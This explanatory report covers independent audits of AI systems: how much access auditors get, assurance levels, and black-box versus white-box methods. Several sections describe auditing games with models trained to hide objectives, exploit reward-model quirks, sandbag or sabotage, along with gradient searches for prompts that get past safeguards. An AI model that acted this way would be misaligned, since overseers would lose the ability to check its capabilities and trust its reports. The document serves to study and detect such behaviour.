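# Independent audits and outside researcher access: verifying AI systems when companies do not cooperate

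## Audits, auditors and kinds of access

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of a company's practices, against a stated claim or standard that ends in a reported conclusion. Some companies audit themselves, and some hire another firm. Journalists, academics, charities and regulators also audit AI systems, sometimes without telling the company. These outsiders start at a disadvantage because the developer holds the code, training data, internal test results and records of user activity, while everyone else sees only a website or app and whatever the company chooses to publish.

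On 6 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, published its first dedicated test results for users under 18. They appear in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, which is the safety report that a developer issues alongside a model. The model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 out of a possible 1 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders. OpenAI drew the test from hard cases in real use, and it warns readers not to treat the scores as estimates of how often bad answers occur in typical use. The self-harm score therefore doesn't show that the chatbot almost never gives a minor a dangerous answer about self-harm, though a parent could easily read it that way.

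The test cases derive from ChatGPT users' own chats, which people outside the company do not have. To check the number, an outsider can instead write new prompts and send them from an account registered to a teenager. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, did this with more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 distinct mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. After OpenAI launched a new teen mode on 18 August, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

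Both figures can be right, because OpenAI scored answers against its own rules for teenagers, and an answer can follow a rule about harmful content and still omit the hotline. Common Sense Media's finding about the product is useful, but OpenAI's 0.987 score remains unchecked.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and audits. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Someone who reran OpenAI's self-harm test on the same model with the same conversations, and got 0.987 again, would have verified the score. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, whether or not anyone has made a claim. The 4,000 prompts are an example. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology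 and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

An audit's result depends on the standard as much as on the measurement. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly articulated expectations, and notes that wider questions about a system's consequences can fall outside it. The expectations for the teen product could come from OpenAI's published principles for under-18 users, a statute, or the auditor. Common Sense Media set its own bar of 95% for the harms it considers most severe, and ChatGPT fell below it on three of the five. An auditor with a bar of 80% might have passed the same answers.

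Audits also differ in timing. A retrospective audit examines what a system has already done, such as a year of hiring decisions. A prospective audit tests a system before release, or on situations that have not yet come up.

### Who does the auditing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relation to the company. An internal auditor is part of the company under audit. An external auditor is an independent party hired by the company, usually under a contract that sets the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is neither part of the company nor paid by it. Regulators are third-party auditors, as are journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired.

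Other writers use "third party" more loosely, which causes confusion. Raji and colleagues follow an older convention from commerce, in which a company does a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual partner does a second-party audit, and "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the purpose do a third-party audit. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar in 2018. By Cen and Alur's definition, that was an external audit. Brundage and colleagues also call auditors third parties even when the audited company pays them, though they want payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Cen and Alur's narrower meaning is more useful when a company refuses to cooperate, because such a company will not hire an auditor.

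### Where uninvited audits come from

Auditing organisations without their consent is much older than AI. The practice grew out of tests for discrimination in housing and employment. In a housing test, two testers, one Black and one white, give a landlord the same income and story and ask about the same flat. In an employment test, a researcher sends employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. One refusal proves little, but the pairs match in everything except race, so a consistent gap across many pairs is strong evidence of discrimination. The method doesn't need cooperation from landlords or employers, and it works better if they don't know they are being tested.

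Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, trace how researchers carried the idea over to software. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside a Black-sounding name than beside a white-sounding one. A year later Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, set out research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. They described five designs:

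- a code audit, in which researchers read the program itself;
- a noninvasive user audit, in which they ask ordinary users what they did and saw;
- a scraping audit, in which a program sends a platform repeated queries and stores the results;
- a sock puppet audit, in which researchers run test accounts that pose as users with chosen traits;
- a crowdsourced audit, in which recruited people do the testing.

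Only the code audit normally depends on the company handing something over. Software is in one respect easier to audit than a landlord or a personnel department, because an auditor can run as many test applications through a program as they like. Cen and Alur point out that a full test of a firm's human recruiters would require gathering everyone involved in hiring and having them judge a set of invented applications, which nobody can do at scale.

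### Model, product, practices and effects

People say "ChatGPT is safe for teenagers" as if it were one claim. It is at least four, and they call for different evidence.

The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text and produces text. The product that people use combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, account settings and other software. For example, Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. There is no separate teen model. Some promises in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), such as safety notifications to parents who have linked their account to their child's, concern only this surrounding software, so testing the model alone cannot show whether OpenAI keeps them.

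Published scores can describe the model alone or the model with the product's safeguards. For the main content-safety tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI ran the model without those safeguards to see how it behaves on its own. For the under-18 tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it kept the under-18 protections on, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

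Audits can also cover a company's practices, such as how it tests before release, who can delay a launch and how it guards its systems against theft. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it and a good result for one component can hide a weakness elsewhere.

Audits can also examine a system's effects on people. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Each part of the software may have worked as designed, but the harm came from what millions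 of people saw as a result, and the evidence for it was in the company's records.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access sees what goes into the system and what comes out. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has this kind of access. Cen and Alur compare auditing this way to crash-testing a car without being able to open the bonnet.

Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, most often the probabilities that the model assigns to words. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and starts to comply 1% of the time. An auditor with black-box access would have to send the request about 100 times, on average, to see the model start to comply once. If the auditor can read the probabilities, a single query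 may be enough to show how likely the model is to do so.

With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes a particular input. Cen and Alur extend the term to the training procedure and source code, though typically not the training data. Each level includes the one below it, since anyone who has the weights can calculate the probabilities, and from them the outputs. Fine-tuning access, which lets the auditor train the model further and observe how its behaviour changes, falls somewhere in between. None of these levels shows what the developers intended or whether they followed their own rules, so an auditor needs documents and interviews to find that out.

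Researchers can get black-box access through an API or a chat interface. An API is a programming interface that lets developers send queries to a model automatically, so a researcher can run thousands of tests overnight. The chat interface is the website or app that ordinary users see, with its added instructions, filters and tools. The API is far more convenient, but a researcher who uses only the API will never come across ChatGPT's parental notifications. Two products can also run different versions of a model under the same name. From 6 August 2026, ChatGPT ran a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July version.

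### Why companies refuse, and why outsiders ask anyway

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for refusing access. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable intellectual property, and that the more an auditor sees, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. Some lawmakers have accepted this argument. The risk-assessment rules in California's consumer privacy act, for example, do not require businesses to reveal trade secrets.

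Privacy is another reason companies limit access. The best evidence of how a chatbot treats people is what it has told them, and those conversations contain details of illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Security is also a major concern, because a thief could copy leaked weights and an attacker could use a detailed description of the safeguards to get round them. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report for this reason. Companies also have legal exposure to consider. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with successful lawsuits, regulatory action, congressional hearings and product recalls.

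These reasons are genuine, but they count more against publishing material than against showing it to an independent person. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms. And when a company refuses access on grounds of confidentiality, an outsider cannot tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding something embarrassing.

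Company reports are not an adequate substitute for inspection either. The people who judge whether a product is safe enough work for a business that wants to release it, and Raji and colleagues list cases where this went badly. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to its plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hiring an outsider does not remove the problem if the company controls publication. The conflicting accounts of a consultancy's audit of HireVue, which makes hiring software, showed this.

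Companies can publish wrong figures even when they act in good faith. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers had relied on the wrong figures for almost three weeks and could not have spotted the mistake themselves. Only the company can produce some figures. In July OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This estimate is closer to what the public wants to know than a score on hard cases, but nobody without the conversations can repeat it.

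### With no permission, by law, or by agreement

What an outsider can learn depends largely on how the access comes about.

Researchers can open accounts, send queries, collect what a system publishes, or ask users to donate records of their own use, all without the company's permission. Common Sense Media worked mostly this way, although it sent OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors. On the day of the launch, its staff had listed what they could not see. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age, how many families have linked accounts, and how often the alerts fail. To test the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI then explained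 that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this condition to its help page. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for that long. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but the lack of alerts is harder to interpret than it first seemed, and OpenAI holds the logs that would settle the question.

In other cases the law compels access. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and it gives approved researchers a way to obtain data that the platforms do not publish. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The law that requires an audit also sets its scope. The New York audit must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and Cen and Alur note that the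 rules require no further assessment.

The remaining kind of access is what a company grants on its own terms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, both contributed evaluations to the GPT-5.6 card. A few companies have gone further and let embedded evaluators work inside the company with internal material. Such arrangements can give evaluators access to things they could not examine through a test account. The contracts are usually negotiated individually, and their terms are rarely made public. Brundage and colleagues warn that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. With the right contract, an evaluator could rerun the self-harm test on OpenAI's own conversations and check whether 0.987 is correct, but could publish the result only if the contract allowed it.

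## What an audit can verify and how much access it needs

OpenAI's self-harm score is a claim about behaviour, and rerunning the test would settle it. Companies also make claims that rerunning a test cannot settle, about what a model is unable to do, what data went into it, who inside the company can stop a launch, and whether a product benefits its users.

### Claims and the evidence that would settle them

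| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | What an outsider can get alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The chatbot gives a hotline number to any teenager who mentions suicide | Answers to many varied prompts, from the version that people use | Most of it, by sending queries |
| Capability | The model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack | Tests by skilled people on a version without safeguards, with further training if possible | Proof that a capability exists, but rarely proof that it does not |
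| Training | The developer left private conversations out of the training data | The data, the training code and the logs | Fragments, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Safeguards inside the company | No model goes out until the safety team has approved it | Decision records, system logs and interviews with staff | Published policies, and whatever whistleblowers reveal |
| Effects | Using the chatbot does not make teenagers lonelier | Records of use matched with records of how people fared, or an experiment | Surveys, donated records and experiments with volunteers |

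Behaviour is the easiest of these for an outsider to test, but even a thousand good answers would not prove the claim that the chatbot always gives a hotline number, although a single answer without one would disprove it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system the auditor sees only from outside.

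Claims about capability are even more lopsided, because an audit can confirm an ability more easily than it can rule one out. A model that writes working attack code for an auditor has that ability, but one that doesn't may lack it, may have been blocked by its safeguards, or may have been prompted badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that setting an upper limit on a system's risks requires testing versions without guardrails, which normally only the developer can supply.

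Querying a model reveals little about how its developer trained it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work in which researchers extracted training text through an API. Recovering a passage is good evidence that it was in the training data, but researchers can conclude little about passages they fail to recover. They can learn far more by searching the data itself. Casper and colleagues describe two studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets, where earlier users had overlooked it.

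Almost all the evidence about a company's internal safeguards is in its own records and the memories of its staff. But no single party has all the evidence about an AI system's effects on people. OpenAI knows how long a teenager spends talking to ChatGPT, but his family and school are more likely to know whether he has stopped seeing his friends.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks with an API should express less confidence than one who has spent two years inside the company. The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, measure the auditor's confidence in the findings, not the company's safety. An auditor could therefore find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

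AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system over a few weeks or months. The company gives the auditor API access to several versions of the model, including the probabilities the model assigns to its output words, and lets the auditor switch safety filters on and off. It also shares some internal documents and lets the auditor interview key staff. The auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities but takes most of the company's statements on trust. This kind of audit can catch dangers that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

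At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor works for months and relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It has grey-box access, reviews records of safety decisions and samples of the training logs, and interviews staff in several departments. It reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, so it could check a figure like 0.987 directly, and confirms that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. These checks are enough to expose sloppy work or cherry-picked results, but they would probably miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

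AAL-3, high assurance, means years of continuous oversight, with white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything. Auditors also track how the company uses its computing hardware, since a large undeclared training run should leave some computing time unaccounted for. Someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4, very high assurance, is for a company that may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues based AAL-4 partly on arms control, and they intend it for uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

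They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few most advanced companies. When they wrote, in January 2026, auditors had carried out early pilots of AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

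Even AAL-1, the lowest level, requires the company's help. Common Sense Media's testing with 4,000 prompts falls short of it because OpenAI gave the testers no extra model versions and no way to turn off the filters. But the scale is a poor guide to the worth of such work, because an uninvited tester doesn't have to take the company's word for as much as an AAL-1 auditor does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw adverse inferences, as established standards in financial auditing provide. This puts much less pressure on a company that never let an auditor in than on one that has agreed to an audit.

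### The argument that queries are not enough

The assurance levels rest on the idea that deeper access makes a better audit. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for this idea. Besides black-box, grey-box and white-box access, they distinguish "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system (code, training data, documentation and internal test results).

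They first object that black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones are worth trying, so they miss rare failures and deliberately planted triggers. Auditors also see only the whole product, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often do not match how they reached them.

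With the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently. Without them, an auditor looking for a prompt that gets past a safeguard has to try one wording after another. With them, the auditor can calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change in each part of the input would move the output towards the forbidden answer. The auditor then makes the most promising change and calculates again. This works best on images, because the brightness of a pixel can change by tiny amounts and a word cannot. For language models, researchers use the gradient to shortlist replacement words and then test them. The prompts they find often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to write.

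With access to the weights, an auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only send queries can collect many conversations in which the chatbot did not pander, but one with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the model's activations and test whether the classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, the model apparently does not represent the difference and is very unlikely to be acting on it. An auditor can also use fine-tuning to look for dormant capabilities. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back.

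A developer can allow all of this without giving its weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could practise first on a mock version of the model, work on site as international nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model.

The professional auditor mathbabe was not persuaded. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that the paper reflects academics writing about a practice that mostly takes place outside universities. Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and list its advantages: it exposes the least information, it works on any kind of model, and it lets the auditor test situations that have not come up yet. They add that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system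 it gives the public and the model behaves the same way under test.

One of Casper and colleagues' own examples shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that outsiders can sometimes use them without white-box access to the model they are testing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of the time, came from researchers who had found them by white-box methods on openly published models and then tried them on the closed ones. The paper establishes which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much better auditors do with them.

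### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors' findings, which is almost never possible in a real audit.

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have quirks, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit a list of them and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it might add a film recommendation to an answer or write numbers with needless decimal places. Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the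 successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access.

The result is striking, but only one team played with API access alone, and the game does not separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data. The data included documents that described the quirks outright, so a team that could search them could have found the answer without looking inside the network.

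Nobody can rerun the contest with the same people, because they now know the secret. The closest thing to a replication is *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, but did not recruit human teams. Simple black-box methods failed on the rebuilt model. Having the original model write the user's next message instead of its own reply had revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely had done so in 11.4%. In the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero. When the researchers looked at the activations, they found one internal feature that became active as the model exploited its quirks. However, they knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the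 feature would have helped an auditing team.

Other researchers have replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as many times as needed. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) talks to the model in hundreds of conversations at once, and it uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted. AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Most of the models do not disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

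With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote a wide variety of text openings and the target model continued them. White-box tools helped less, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone.

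Sheshadri and colleagues trace much of this to the agent, which often ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead that the tool had produced. In one case, the model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests. A white-box tool came close to revealing this by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The result therefore reflects the limits of a fairly small AI auditor as much as those of white-box access, and a skilled person might have done better with the same clue. Anthropic had a similarly disappointing result in 2026 when it gave AI predictors a few looks at a model's activations, using tools that had helped in earlier games. None of the three tools did better than a predictor that only read transcripts.

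The best AuditBench tools are black-box in the sense that they never look inside the model, but they do bypass the usual chat format or force the model to begin its reply with chosen words. A chat website doesn't let users do either, and an API may not, so an auditor without the company's cooperation may have only the methods that scored 35.5%.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, in which auditors had to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on capability tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The others performed normally but had odd mannerisms. A second team, with 160 working hours and access to the models' activations, judged one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it judged two correctly, which is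 still worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not show which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding anything, and permission to fine-tune was very useful for that purpose.

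Auditors can find problems more easily when a model does not try to hide them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly, and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

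Companies and auditors argue mostly about access to the model. OpenAI, for example, did not let outside investigators query the main model involved in its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues (including Cen, of Cen and Alur) asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access.

Their method replaces the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to reach the audit's conclusion from whatever the auditor may see. They then vary three things:

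- access, which starts with the model's final output, adds the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then opens the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its calculation) one by one, from the output end inwards;
- data, the number of queries or transcripts that the auditor has;
- computing power, which they measure by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

For each combination of access level and number of queries, researchers train the probe and score it on cases it has not seen, repeating the process 64 times with different random choices. They then draw contour lines through the combinations that score the same. If a contour connects little access and many queries to full access and few queries, the auditor can use more queries in place of access, or more access in place of queries. If more access never changes the score, the auditor can manage without it.

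The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs at each point, which makes every combination look better than it would in a typical run. But a better-designed probe might do better with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

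Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A is which of the two groups the person belongs to, and E is the average. The outer bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If a lender's model approved 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, Δ would be 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, pushing some towards equal treatment of two groups and others away from it so that the gaps between groups would vary widely. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries to each classifier, half from each group. With a probe of 10,000 parameters or more, going from few queries to many reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03,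 because the gap depends on outputs, which the auditor already has. The auditor can estimate the gap by averaging the outputs for each group and subtracting.

In the second task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and the developer cheats by sending its response to another. A lender could hide discrimination this way by reporting a decision about a different applicant. To make the fraud hard to spot, the researchers substituted a similar case on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. This task used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to detect whether each response was honest.

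They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen faked response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

With outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was, because a bare yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. An uninvited auditor who sees only these outputs therefore cannot make up for missing access with more queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. Even full access raised the average score only to about 0.7.

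The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The probe had to detect lies in examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest answers. In these examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

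With access to one hidden layer, the probe needed far fewer transcripts, on average, to reach a similar score. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, it scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The difference between 0.92 and 0.90 is small, and both are averages over models that differed a good deal. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was the only model on which enough extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

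These scores drop sharply on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes, unchanged, on three new situations. In one, a model denies knowing something because the user has said he means harm. In another, it gives a different answer under pressure from its usual one, and in the last it claims the opposite of its own established self-description. With the most data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the answers given under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts of the old lies tended to lower the scores on new lies slightly, and for some kinds of lie so did more access. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise a model that has been ordered to lie. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score would therefore greatly overestimate how well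 the probes detect lies that nobody ordered.

The experiments were much simpler than an audit of ChatGPT would be. In two of the three tasks the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on made-up data, and the third used lies that a model was instructed to tell. Auditors also can't use the method to predict how much a particular refusal of access will weaken an audit, because drawing the contours requires full access to the models and the right answers. Still, the reason queries were enough to measure the fairness gap should apply to larger systems, since a claim about average outputs can be checked from the outputs themselves. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, rather than access alone.

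### Records that the company could have changed

The cheating developer in the second task was careless. It swapped the input but passed on the substitute's genuine activations, so the probe could detect the mismatch. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations consistently across many layers is harder than flipping an answer. It is still possible, so an auditor who receives logs or activations from the company has to ask where they came from.

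Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that white-box access is also insufficient when the company could have altered what it shows. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have tampered with it. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the company controls get 1, since the agent cannot rewrite them but the company can. Evidence gets 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of each record, which exposes any later change. It gets 3 only if the records come from hardware that certifies which program produced them, so that the company could not have invented them. An auditor who can read all of a model's weights and the company's logs could therefore still have only grade 1 evidence.

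They grade the auditor's independence from the company in the same way, and also the independence of any AI system that does the auditing from the one under audit. The lowest of the three grades counts for the whole audit. The last of them puts a limit on what computing power can buy. If an AI auditor shares a model family with its target, the two are likely to share blind spots. Let ρ be the correlation between the mistakes of any two auditing agents. Then n agents are worth only

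n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. This is a calculation and not a measurement, and the right value of ρ for a real audit is anyone's guess.

An unaltered record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that took digital fingerprints of public web pages and had to set aside 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of part of a page can be genuine without verifying the rest. They propose that every important record include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

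## Testing a public AI product by sending it queries

An auditor who queries a public AI product records its answers firsthand, so the company has no chance to alter the records. The auditor follows much the same steps for any product: choosing a claim to test, writing prompts, setting up accounts, repeating the queries, grading the answers, checking the graders, and estimating how much chance could have affected the result. None of these steps requires the company's agreement, although its terms of service may forbid some of them.

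*Gender Shades* (2018), a famous early audit of this kind, tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to services sold by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, but error rates varied widely by sex and skin tone. No service misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, while the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

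IBM and Microsoft responded publicly and promised improvements. Megvii did not, but all three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that naming a company pressures it to improve, though nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too. The retest also used the original photographs, and the companies may have improved more on those faces than on others.

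### Prompts that differ in one respect

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) adapted this kind of audit to chatbots in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They used it to test whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, serves customers equally well whichever dialect of English they write in.

Prompts should resemble what people really ask. The ideal source is the product's own users, but recruiting them is slow and expensive, so Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, with questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. Using Amazon's own questions also made it harder for the company to object that the test was unfair. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a bad answer, which depends on the product. Not answering a direct question is a failure for a shopping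 assistant but may be appropriate for a maths tutor. For Rufus, the researchers counted an answer as bad if it was factually wrong, asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information.

They then used paired testing, the method of the old housing tests, with two prompts that differ only in one trait of the writer. It is harder to change only the dialect of a prompt than to change only a name. Earlier studies had paired tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English by paid online workers. The workers had instructions to fix punctuation and expand acronyms, and some also removed swear words that they had been told to keep. In more than 10% of pairs, the original tweet contained more swearing than its translation, so a model that responded worse to the original might have been responding to the swearing.

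Harvey and colleagues avoided this by using Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English according to grammatical rules that linguists have documented. They rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard version. They also used four levels of formality, from the original text to text with typing errors and no capitals or punctuation. Thirty questions in 24 versions each made 720 prompts. The researchers typed them all into the app from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one so earlier questions could not influence later answers.

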